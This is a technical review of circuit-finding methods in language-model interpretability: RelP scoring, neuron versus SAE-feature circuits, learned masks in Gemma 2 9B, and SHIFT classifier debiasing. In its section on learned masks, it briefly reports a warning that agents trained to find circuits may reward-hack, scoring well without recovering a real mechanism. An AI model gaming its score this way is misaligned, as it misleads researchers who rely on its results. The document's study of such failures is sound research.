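Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact effects on the name-completion task in eight models. RelP improved most on attribution patching for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. But they summed the scores over all coordinates of a vector before comparing them, so these figures do not show how accurate RelP is for a single neuron or feature.

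They also searched for agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, using the SAEs of Marks and colleagues and three of the four sentence structures. The feature circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with ten-step integrated gradients, and finding them took much less compute. RelP did better than integrated gradients on neuron circuits, and also on feature circuits when the attention and MLP error nodes were left out.

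But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues kept the original kind of neuron baseline, and the gap between features and neurons remained. So a better ranking alone did not make neurons competitive, which suggests that switching to inner neurons matters more.

Arora and colleagues also describe RelP as the best method on the circuit tasks in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, where the nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs. Methods are scored by how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, RelP and attribution patching both average 0.08, and random circuits average 0.74. To three decimal places, the published task scores average 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for attribution patching. RelP's advantage over the simpler method thus depends on the model and the kind of node.

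For the most important neurons, the choice between RelP and integrated gradients may not matter much either. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applied both methods to inner neurons in Pythia-1B. The two top 50 lists shared 44 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the study's final circuit ranked in the top 35 under both methods.

### Circuits of about 200 neurons

In Llama, circuits of about 200 inner neurons found with RelP had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sentence structures. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 inner neurons each, or 458,752 at every token position.

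SAE features still did as well or better in some of the comparisons:

| Model and search | Circuits of inner neurons compared with SAE feature circuits |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients | somewhat larger |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RelP | about the same size |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unpaired sentences | considerably smaller |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | similar, with features still slightly ahead in places |

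RelP slightly improved the feature circuits for MLP outputs but not those for the residual stream.

The unpaired search uses only one sentence of each pair and compares each node with zero, so the score is the gradient times the node's activation. This makes the search harder because a node can now score highly even if its activation is the same for singular and plural subjects and so carries no information about number. Inner neurons still needed much smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP again improved on integrated gradients. The results were similar when Arora and colleagues tested the circuits with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The task was still far from ordinary text, since the sentences followed the same templates and the output measure compared the right verb with its wrong form.

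For Gemma-2-2B, Arora and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The wider SAEs did not make the circuits much smaller. The Gemma-2-2B experiment is the most direct check on the original study, which also used that model. Arora and colleagues did not rerun Pythia-70M.

A circuit of MLP neurons also omits attention, which presumably keeps running in every test, including the one with all nodes ablated. If so, the near-perfect scores mean that 200 neurons supply nearly everything the MLPs contribute when attention is working. Only attention can move information about the subject's number from the subject to the verb, so the circuit does not explain that step. The circuits of Marks and colleagues at least include features of the attention outputs.

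Arora and colleagues also estimated links between neurons. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible links per sentence, and scored each link with RelP. They blocked the gradient through the MLPs between the two neurons so the score measured only direct influence. About 100,000 links gave a faithfulness of over 80 per cent, higher than with the same number of links chosen by integrated gradients.

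But the ablation formula sets neurons, not individual links, to their mean values. A neuron leaves the circuit once it loses all its incoming or all its outgoing links. If the ablation works as the formula describes, a false link between two neurons that both stay in the circuit would not affect the score. A graph with 100,000 links is also much too large for anyone to read.

### Whether people can read the neurons

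One reply is that circuit size is not the main reason to use SAE features. Yin and colleagues, for example, prefer them because they make circuits easier to interpret, even though the search then takes more computation. A circuit of 500 readable features could well be more useful than one of 200 unreadable neurons.

Marks and colleagues collected ratings that seem to support this, since raters found influential features much easier to interpret than influential neurons. But these ratings have the same problem as the comparison of sizes. The raters saw only the original kind of neuron, not inner neurons, and there is no particular reason the original kind should be easy to interpret.

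Arora and colleagues examined the inner neurons in a 500-neuron circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase. One neuron in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. Neurons in Llama can also take negative values, and one in layer 19 does so on English plural subjects such as "they". Its positive values are harder to describe but seem to occur on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

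In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and respond to the noun's grammatical number. Those at "cars" are in late layers and mostly concern the number of the upcoming verb. The feature circuits for Pythia and Gemma have a similar order.

However, finding these patterns took close inspection. Arora and colleagues also had automatically generated descriptions of each neuron, one for positive and one for negative values, and many of these seem unrelated to grammar. The description of the layer 17 neuron's positive values mentions words for qualities or categories, not plural nouns. Descriptions of other high-scoring neurons at the subject mention chemical production or the word "Times". Either the descriptions are poor, or the neurons respond to several things, including grammatical number. Arora and colleagues acknowledge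 that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They had more success with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which they put to the chat version of the same Llama model. They found 257 neurons with high scores for this question, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, rescaling the activations changed the model's top answer in ways that fit the label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

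Some inner neurons therefore have labels that correctly predict the effect of changing them, which is stronger evidence than a readability rating. But the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the 257, and Arora and colleagues chose them partly because their descriptions made sense, so the experiment does not show how readable the others are. In a fair comparison, the same raters would judge the most influential inner neurons and the most influential features for the same task.

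### What a small circuit shows

Circuit size is weak evidence that SAE features are closer than neurons to the units in which the model computes. The original comparison seemed to support this because far fewer features than neurons were enough to produce the behaviour, but most of that difference disappears when inner neurons are the baseline. SAE features may still be the model's own units.

Circuit size would be weak evidence for features even if their circuits had been smaller, because it depends on how one chooses the units. Suppose a researcher trained a single direction in a middle layer's residual stream to separate singular subjects from plural ones. A circuit with that direction as its only node might recover most of the model's preference for the right verb. It would be smaller than any circuit of neurons or SAE features, but only because the researcher had trained its one unit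 to encode the subject's number. Gao and colleagues make the related point that circuits in a learned basis may reflect the researcher's abstractions as well as the model's mechanisms.

The same caution applies to the 200 neurons. Inner neurons are part of the model, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, but a small and faithful set of them can still give a misleading explanation. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues, warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance, even in models designed for interpretability.

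Error nodes make it hard to say whether the comparison favours neurons or features. The experiments follow the original study in counting each error as a single node, which makes feature circuits look smaller than they are. However, the errors also depend on how well the SAEs were trained. If better SAEs moved information about grammatical number out of the errors and into a few features, the feature circuits might become smaller and more faithful. The experiments therefore compare neurons with particular published SAEs and do not establish what features in general can do.

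The task's simplicity may also favour neurons. In these templates, the right verb form depends only on whether one noun is plural. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, chemical terms and French verbs would look like a clean plural detector here because the sentences contain no chemistry or French. Its other meanings would interfere in more varied text, so SAE features should have an advantage there. Testing on 40 more pairs from the same templates cannot reveal this advantage.

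The result may also depend on the architecture. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs, which Llama and Gemma have and Pythia lacks, may let a model represent more features without making its neurons less sparse. The 18-neuron circuit in Pythia-1B is some evidence that small neuron circuits do not require gates, although the study that found it evaluated neurons together with attention heads.

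### Neurons and features on other tasks

Mueller and colleagues compared features with neurons in a way that does not depend on circuit size. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark directly tests whether SAE features match the variables that a task seems to require, though it does not include subject–verb agreement.

One multiple-choice question labels its options A to D, and its right answer is D. A second question labels its options W to Z, and its right answer is the second option, X. A model might first find the position of the right answer and then look up the letter at that position. If some features encode the position, copying their values from the second question into the first should make the model answer B, the first question's second option. If the features encode the letter itself, the model should answer X. The score is the percentage of these swaps that produce the predicted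 answer.

Mueller and colleagues took SAE features from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and trained a mask to choose the features that carry each variable. They did the same with the plain coordinates of the activation. They also trained new directions for each variable and, as a baseline, swapped the whole activation. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Directions trained for the variable | Plain coordinates | SAE features | Whole activation |
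|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Letter of the right option | 95 | 84 | 73 | 61 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's country | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| The carried 1 in two-digit addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

SAE features did worse than plain coordinates in every row, though no method did better than chance on addition. In the best single layer, they even did worse than the whole activation at isolating the position of the right option, at 65 per cent against 77. The SAE's reconstruction error may be partly responsible. If copying the features leaves the first question's error in place, any position information that error contains still points to the old answer.

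The plain coordinates in these tests are mostly from the residual stream, the kind of neuron that produced large circuits for agreement. They can do well here because the score does not depend on how many coordinates the mask selects. A variable spread over hundreds of coordinates would make a large circuit but could still be easy to isolate. The two studies therefore address different questions. Arora and colleagues show that small agreement circuits do not require SAE features, and Mueller and colleagues show that the features they tested are no better than plain coordinates at isolating several other variables.

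The directions trained for each variable usually did best, so Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions in general are better units than single coordinates. But these directions were trained on the variable they had to isolate, an advantage SAE features did not have. Mueller and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for the poor addition scores, that some variables may not correspond to directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition based on the benchmark, methods that use nonlinear functions to look for variables brought substantial improvements. If the model stores a variable nonlinearly, neither a single neuron nor a single SAE feature would be the right unit for it.

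## Circuits found by learned masks in Gemma 2 9B

The searches that found the agreement circuits for Pythia, Gemma-2-2B and Llama score each node separately and keep those with the highest scores. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) instead trained a mask that selects all the nodes together, using a Google model with about nine billion parameters. They used one of the resulting circuits to work out how the model handles a small programming task, then wrote an input that the intact model should get wrong if their explanation was correct, and the model did get it wrong.

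### SAEs at four layers

Marks and colleagues used three SAEs per layer. This approach would require 126 SAEs for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 240 for a Llama model with 80 layers. Caples and colleagues used four in total, all on the residual stream and roughly ten layers apart, although Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had already published the *Gemma Scope* SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 9B.

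Caples and colleagues used only four SAEs, which let them leave out the error nodes. Their circuits therefore contain only features, so error nodes, which nobody can interpret, can't contribute to the circuits' scores. Without error nodes, each SAE's inaccuracies carry into later layers, and the next SAE adds its own. If, as a simplification, each SAE preserves 95 per cent of the information a task needs, 0.95⁴ or 81 per cent is left after four SAEs. With one in each of the 42 layers, 0.95⁴² or 12 per cent would be left.

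The residual stream suits this approach because all information passing from one layer to the next goes through it. If the model still does the task when only 15 features vary at layer 20 and all others are fixed at their means, those 15 carry everything about the input that the later layers need. But this approach doesn't show what happens between two SAEs. A commenter on *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* argued that, in the extreme case, a single SAE on the last layer could preserve the model's behaviour almost perfectly and give hardly any insight into how the model produced it.

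Caples and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not show how or when the model computes something. They did not estimate links in the circuits, and the arrows in their diagrams only show the direction in which attention can move information. They had not yet compared different numbers or positions of SAEs.

### Training the mask

Give every feature at every position a switch *m*ᵢ, which is 1 if the feature belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With mean ablation, the feature's activation *f*ᵢ becomes

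*m*ᵢ *f*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ) × (mean of *f*ᵢ at that position)

The set of switches is the mask. In symbols, the search tries to minimise roughly

(mismatch between the circuit's logit difference and the model's) + *λ* × (sum of the *m*ᵢ)

Each feature in the circuit costs *λ*, so a larger *λ* gives a smaller circuit. Trying every combination is impossible, and gradient descent cannot handle a switch that jumps from 0 to 1. Caples and colleagues therefore used continuous sparsification, a method from Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*. It makes each switch a smooth function of an adjustable number *s*ᵢ:

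*m*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* *s*ᵢ))

Training adjusts the *s*ᵢ while *β* rises from 1 to a large value. The table shows how this forces a decision.

| *s*ᵢ | Switch at *β* = 1 | At *β* = 10 | At *β* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Early in training, all the switches are partly open, so the output changes gradually with *s*ᵢ. By the end, only the sign of *s*ᵢ matters, and it determines whether the feature is included.

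Savarese and colleagues wanted to compress image classifiers, so they trained the network's weights along with the mask. Explaining an existing model requires keeping its weights fixed. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) had already applied the method to frozen transformers, with masks over weights and a final *β* of 200. Others had learned masks over the links between attention heads and MLPs, so Caples and colleagues' new step was to learn a mask over SAE features.

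Ranking by indirect effect measures each feature in the intact model, where the later features it acts through are all present. Suppose feature A changes the output by 2, but only through ten later features that contribute 0.2 each. A threshold of 0.5 keeps A and discards all ten, so A can no longer affect the output. A learned mask has to reproduce the output with the discarded features ablated, so training will either keep some of the ten or drop A. Caples and colleagues think masks do better because they avoid stranded features like A, but they have shown this only in a toy example. They suggest re-estimating the effects inside a thresholded circuit, where a stranded feature should have none.

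Mask training also handles redundant features differently from ranking. When either of two features is enough, as in an OR gate, a ranking may miss both. Mask training keeps one of them, because removing one lowers the loss by *λ* without harming the output, but removing the other as well would ruin it. Which one it keeps may be arbitrary.

### Tasks and scores

Caples and colleagues tried four tasks. In two of them, the model has to predict what Python will print. They chose these two because smaller models cannot do them. When Python cannot carry out an instruction, it prints an error message that begins with "Traceback".

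| Task | Example | Right continuation | Masks compared with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a relative clause | The carpenters that the dancers praise | are | slightly better |
| Looking up a dictionary key | `age["Maria"]`, when "Maria" is not in the dictionary | Traceback | much better |
| Looking up a list item | `scores[8]`, when the list has six items | Traceback | better |
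| Name completion | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | better, but both need many features |

On the dictionary task, circuits found with integrated gradients always recovered less than half of the model's performance. Learned masks did far better, although this task required more features than the others. Of all the circuits, one reached 95 per cent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

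For agreement, Caples and colleagues looked most closely at a circuit of 55 features over four SAEs, or about 14 per SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, about 500 nodes recover most of the performance, but they are spread over 78 SAEs, or about 6 per SAE. The models and scores differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the reduction in circuit size seems to come from using SAEs at fewer places in the model.

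Name completion shows a drawback of this placement. A name has to reach the end of the model, so each of the four SAEs needs a feature for it, even if the layers in between don't change it. Caples and colleagues expected this and included the task as a stress test. They propose training SAEs on the difference between the residual stream at two layers, such as 10 and 20, so that the features represent only what the layers in between added.

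Integrated gradients on the same features is the only baseline. Caples and colleagues wanted to try masks over neurons but had not done so. The omission matters because Arora and colleagues found that neurons inside the MLP are competitive with SAE features on this model. The mean ablation values may also be miscalculated. A reader who reused the published code reported that it divides by the number of batches instead of the number of examples, which would make the means noisier than they should be. Nobody has measured how much this changes the scores.

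### A mistake predicted from the circuit

The dictionary task starts with a line such as `age = {"Bob": 12, "Alice": 15, "Tom": 19}`, followed by a lookup of one entry. Python prints 12 for `age["Bob"]` and an error message for `age["Maria"]`, because "Maria" is not a key.

Caples and colleagues found that the circuit depends heavily on features that detect duplicates, meaning tokens that have already occurred in the text. If these features are active on the requested name, the model gives its value; otherwise it switches to tokens such as "Traceback". But the features respond to any repeated token, whether or not it is a dictionary key. The model would therefore be using a shortcut that should fail when the name occurs in the dictionary only as a value.

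| Prompt | Has the name occurred before? | Is it a key? | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key present | yes | yes | its value |
| Key missing | no | no | Traceback |
| Keys and values swapped | yes | no | Traceback |

To test this, they swapped the keys and values:

`age = {19: "Isabella", 11: "Emma", 17: "Tom", 18: "Ethan", 12: "Ava"}`

They then asked for `age["Ethan"]`. The keys are now numbers, so Python would print an error message. With nothing ablated, Gemma gave "1" a probability of 66 per cent and ranked "Traceback" fourth, at 8 per cent. "1" is the first digit of 18, the number next to "Ethan". With an ordinary dictionary, in which "Ethan" was a key with the value 18, the model had correctly given "1" a probability of 95 per cent.

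No faithfulness score could have revealed this, because the prompts used for the search all belong to the first two rows of the table, where "the name has occurred before" and "the name is a key" are always true or false together. A model that checked for keys would behave the same on these prompts as a model that checked for duplicates, so holding some back for testing would not help. The swapped dictionary distinguishes the two rules without ablation, so the result does not depend on a choice of replacement value. It also tests the labels, which do not affect the scores. Labelling the duplicate features "existing key" would have led to the wrong prediction.

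Still, this is only one prompt, and all five numbers in its dictionary start with 1, so the answer "1" does not show that Gemma looked up the number next to "Ethan". The swapped layout is also unusual for a dictionary called "age", which alone might make the model less likely to predict an error. One control would be to keep the swapped dictionary and ask for "Maria", who is not in it. If the account is right, Gemma's top prediction should be "Traceback". If Gemma answers "1" again, the duplicate isn't causing the mistake.

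One might also guess this weakness without any circuit, by suspecting that the model matches names carelessly. To connect the mistake to the circuit, one could ablate the duplicate features on the swapped prompt and see whether the probability of "Traceback" rises. Caples and colleagues mention that they could try to fix the bug by editing the circuit, as Marks and colleagues did with a classifier, but they had not done so.

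Gao and colleagues predicted from their bracket-counting circuit that the diluted signal should shrink in inverse proportion to the length of the text. Predicting how the mistake depends on length is harder to get right by luck than predicting only that it occurs. For the dictionary circuit, one could vary where the duplicate appears, for instance by placing it in a comment above the dictionary, and compare the model's errors with the activations of the duplicate features.

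### When the mask fits only the score

The main objection to learned masks is that training rewards any set of features that produces the right output under ablation, even if the model normally relies on others. Mask training never estimates what a feature does in the intact model. Caples and colleagues raised this concern themselves and ran three checks.

One check ablated five random subsets of 14 features from the 55-feature agreement circuit, first in the circuit alone and then in the full model. If the model relied on other features, its performance would hold up while the circuit's fell. Many of the results were similar in both settings, which suggests that the model does use these features. Another check ablated the whole circuit in the full model, for agreement and for the dictionary task. Completeness was close to the ideal of 0, although circuits found with integrated gradients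 sometimes scored slightly better. This would be expected if masks keep one of several redundant features, because the others stay active when the circuit is ablated, but the difference is small.

The remaining check used ten masks trained with different values of *λ*. Features in the smaller circuits nearly always also appeared in the larger ones. This rules out one kind of instability, but the masks differed only in the size of the penalty. Ten runs from different random starting points, or on different prompts, would better test whether only these features work.

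They do not report a separate score for prompts withheld from mask training. Such a score matters when there are so many switches to adjust. When Yin and colleagues trained their grammar classifier on SAE features without a sparsity penalty, it was right on 99.4 per cent of the training sentences but only 71.1 per cent of new ones. Withheld prompts would reveal whether a mask has adapted to particular names or numbers, but not whether it has adapted to the ablation itself, because the test uses the same ablation.

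Later work suggests that the second problem is real. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, learned masks over the links between attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they searched for another with an added penalty for reusing its links. For name completion, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 links, with only 96 in common. Each was 100 per cent accurate with all other links set to zero. Twenty runs without the penalty, differing only in their random starting points, averaged 99.95 per cent accuracy with about 987 links each, and only 20 links appeared in all of them.

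Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation, but their completeness scores make this less certain. Ablating the first circuit leaves nearly all of the second one's links in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 per cent, about chance. If the second circuit worked independently in the intact model, it should have kept accuracy high. It may work only when everything else is set to zero, or both circuits may need some of the 96 links they share.

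Other results partly support the importance of the shared links. Chen and colleagues found three links that on their own give the right name 87 per cent of the time. Removing any one from the full model barely changes accuracy, but removing any two lowers it to about 31 per cent. When they removed all three from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52 per cent. When they excluded the three from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80 per cent on the full task. They found good circuits without the three links only after splitting the task by the order of the names. So most of a learned circuit may be replaceable, apart from a small core that is much harder to replace.

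The training objective also affects how much the learned circuits overlap. With another mask method, Chen and colleagues compared a loss based only on the task's answer with one that matches the model's probabilities for all tokens. On name completion, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their combined links under the first loss and 34 per cent under the second. Caples and colleagues match only the logit difference, one number per prompt, which constrains a mask less than matching the whole output would. It is unknown whether SAE features at four layers allow as many alternative circuits as links in GPT-2 do, but adding the same overlap penalty to their search could test this.

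In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the faithfulness score itself, which in their study measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the model's. They compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods, one of which learns masks, on four tasks in pretrained models. In 13 to 24 per cent of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the model's answers on other prompts. Some mismatch between the two measures is unavoidable, because a small change in probability can flip an answer and a large one may not. But when they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the other circuit scored better in 96, so ablating the rest of the model caused at least part of the mismatch.

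Geng and colleagues also built circuits without a search, by swapping components in and out of known ones. Under mean ablation, the kind Caples and colleagues use, the worse circuit scored higher in 6 to 25 per cent of pairs, depending on the task. A search that optimises such a score can exploit these errors, and a more powerful search may exploit them more effectively. However, Geng and colleagues also measured agreement with the model's answers under ablation, so the circuit they counted as better is not necessarily the one the intact model uses.

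*MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, warns that a high score may reflect reward hacking and calls for three further checks: the circuit should contain previously identified components, the behaviour should collapse without the circuit, and a random circuit of the same size should fail. Caples and colleagues ran the second check. The dictionary task has no earlier circuit to compare with, so inputs like the swapped dictionary are more valuable there. If a second mask with little overlap led to a different account of the task, researchers could construct inputs for which the two accounts predict different answers and see which prediction matches the intact model's output.

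## Editing a classifier through its circuit

A swapped dictionary tested the account of Gemma 2 9B's circuit with a new input. Researchers can also test such an account by editing the model. If they understand what a feature does, they should be able to predict what the model loses without it. Marks and colleagues built a test of this kind, called Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), around a classifier that can get every training example right for the wrong reason.

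### Male professors and female nurses

The texts come from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier that detects gender does as well on it as one that detects profession. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

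To build the classifier, Marks and colleagues averaged a model's residual stream over all the tokens of a biography and fit a linear function to predict the profession from the average. In Pythia-70M they used layer 4, the second to last. In Gemma-2-2B many layers did equally well on biographies like those in the training set, so they picked layer 22, where the classifier did worst on the balanced test set. That choice left the most room for improvement, so the gain from editing may be smaller at other layers.

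They then search for the features that most affect the probability of the right label. There are no paired inputs, so they use zero as the baseline for each feature. A person inspects each feature in the circuit and decides whether it relates to the profession. For example, a feature in Pythia's layer 3 detects words about women in women's biographies and promotes "husband" and "née", so they remove it. They keep a layer 2 feature that is active on "RN" and "nurse".

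Pythia's circuit has 67 features, of which 55 were judged irrelevant. Gemma's has 46, of which 43 were judged irrelevant. SHIFT sets the irrelevant features to zero. An optional last step refits the linear function on the same male professors and female nurses, with those features still at zero.

The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the prediction matches the person's gender, counting a prediction of "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

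| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
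| SHIFT with refitting | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Because the four groups are equally large, profession and gender accuracy together determine the classifier's accuracy on the familiar and unfamiliar combinations. The original Pythia classifier is right on about 99 per cent of male professors and female nurses, but on only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT lowers the first figure to about 92 per cent and raises the second to about 84 per cent.

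In Gemma, the edit removes the gender bias but also lowers accuracy on male professors and female nurses from almost 100 per cent to about 78. Refitting repairs this loss, and in both models profession accuracy then matches that of the oracle, a classifier trained on balanced data with the right labels.

Refitting is also the harder test of the edit, because gender still predicts every training label and the linear function could learn to use it again if it were still easy to read from the activations. Gender accuracy stays close to 50% in both models, which suggests that the 55 or 43 listed features included most of those that made gender easy to read.

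### The comparisons

Concept bottleneck probing is the only competing method in the table that, like SHIFT, doesn't need balanced labels. A researcher chooses 20 words related to the task, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and takes the model's vector for each. The method represents each biography by its cosine similarities with these vectors and trains a linear classifier to predict the profession from them. Because this classifier trains on the biased data, the fair comparison is with SHIFT after refitting, which does better in both models. Without refitting, SHIFT does much worse than concept bottleneck probing in Gemma.

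Removing randomly chosen features has no effect, but this control is as weak here as it would be for the agreement circuits. Removing 55 random features from the 67 in Pythia's circuit would be more informative.

The feature skyline uses the balanced labels instead of human judgement to choose which circuit features to remove. It removes as many as SHIFT does, choosing those that contribute most to gender accuracy. Because its scores are similar to SHIFT's, Marks and colleagues conclude that people chose the best features to remove, or nearly the best. But similar scores are partly guaranteed, because the two sets of removed features must overlap. In Pythia, any two sets of 55 features from a circuit of 67 share at least 43, and in Gemma, any two sets of 43 from a circuit of 46 share at least 40. The scores for the worst group in Pythia are better evidence for human judgement, since SHIFT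 scores 76.0 and the skyline 62.9. A feature that contributes to gender accuracy can also help predict the profession, and the skyline's ranking doesn't account for this.

The neuron skyline does the same with neurons, setting them to their means. It works much less well, and in Gemma it makes the classifier worse. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most important for gender also matter for profession. They had planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They used the same kinds of neurons as in their agreement baseline, which excluded neurons inside the MLP, so those might still allow a cleaner edit.

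### What a successful edit shows

Unlike faithfulness and completeness, SHIFT tests the labels. Shuffling the labels in Pythia's circuit would lead someone to remove some profession features and keep some gender features, and the edit would probably fail. The edit's success is therefore causal evidence that the features labelled as irrelevant carry gender information and that the classifier can work without them.

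But the test only separates features related to the profession from those that aren't. Swapping the labels "female names" and "words about women" would not change the result, because SHIFT removes both features. The labels in the agreement circuit, such as "end of plural noun phrase", are more specific, and this kind of edit would not test whether those details are correct.

SHIFT needs only a list of features, not the links between them, because it removes the early and late gender features together. One could test a link by removing only the pronoun features at the model's input and checking whether the later gender features that the diagram connects to them become inactive.

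The edit does not need a circuit that spans several layers. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the Pythia experiment with different sets of SAEs. The 16 SAEs of the original design, at the embeddings and in layers 0 to 4, gave a profession accuracy of 88 per cent. A single SAE on the residual stream of layer 4, which supplies the classifier's input, gave 90 per cent. This SAE was of a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations.

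The edit also does not test the part of the circuit that is supposed to recognise the profession, which has 12 features in Pythia and only 3 in Gemma. After refitting, the linear function can use everything in the residual stream that the edit left in place, including features outside the circuit and the SAE's error. Gemma's 95.0 per cent could therefore come largely from information that its circuit omits. Removing the 3 features that people kept would test this part directly. If the account is right, the classifier should get worse at recognising professions and still respond to gender.

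### Deleting the words instead

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple to validate the method. Ten of the 55 features removed from Pythia belong to the SAE at the embeddings, where the model has not yet processed the text, so a feature can only reflect the token itself.

| Edit to the Pythia classifier, without refitting | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
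|---|---|---|
| All 55 features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 embedding features removed | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 removed | 84 | 58.5 |

The 10 embedding features account for most of the edit's effect. They are single-word features, a kind that SAEs find even in models with random weights. The 45 later features also contribute, but many of them may only relay that a pronoun is present.

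Without an SAE, a classifier can do about as well as SHIFT with refitting. The post describes an experiment that deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on layer 1 of Pythia. The classifier reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, with 89.2 per cent in the worst group. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deletion reached only 86.5 per cent.

Deleting words requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas inspecting a circuit could reveal a bias nobody had suspected. The experiment doesn't demonstrate this advantage of SHIFT, because the researchers built the bias into the data themselves. SHIFT may also succeed here only because removing the features amounts to deleting the words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails.

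Testing this requires a task in which the unwanted signal is not tied to particular words. The post suggests improving a classifier that detects deception, or removing a bias toward flattery from a reward model, which scores answers during training. It criticizes the dataset but describes the method as still promising.

### SHIFT as a benchmark score

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic measure of SAE quality, which they call spurious correlation removal (SCR). They fit a biased classifier, remove a fixed number of features and compute

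score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

A score of 1 means the edit recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias. By this formula, SHIFT without refitting would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 in Pythia and 0.30 in Gemma.

At first, a language model replaced the person who judged which features were related to the unwanted concept. Karvonen and colleagues found that they could also do without a judge by training a second classifier on the unwanted label and removing the features that contributed most to it. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81, and the version without it takes seconds. But because no one reads the features, this version no longer tests whether people can understand them, and it resembles the feature skyline more than SHIFT. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which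 uses the score, states explicitly that the refitting step is missing too.

The direction of the bias depended on the model and the training settings. In these experiments, the Pythia classifiers relied mostly on gender, while those for Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. The best edit in Gemma was therefore to remove profession features, which raised gender accuracy from 64 to 83 per cent.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight measures, including SCR, to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Besides the biographies, SCR uses Amazon reviews, where the two signals are the product category and whether the review is favourable. The standard design, which Marks and colleagues used for Pythia, scored lowest on SCR. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, scored highest in Gemma-2-2B at the usual levels of sparsity, although they reconstruct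 activations slightly less well than some other types. They also generally improved with more features, while most other types got worse. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wide SAEs of the other types split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so removing 20 of them leaves much of the concept in place. In Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka SAEs had no such advantage.

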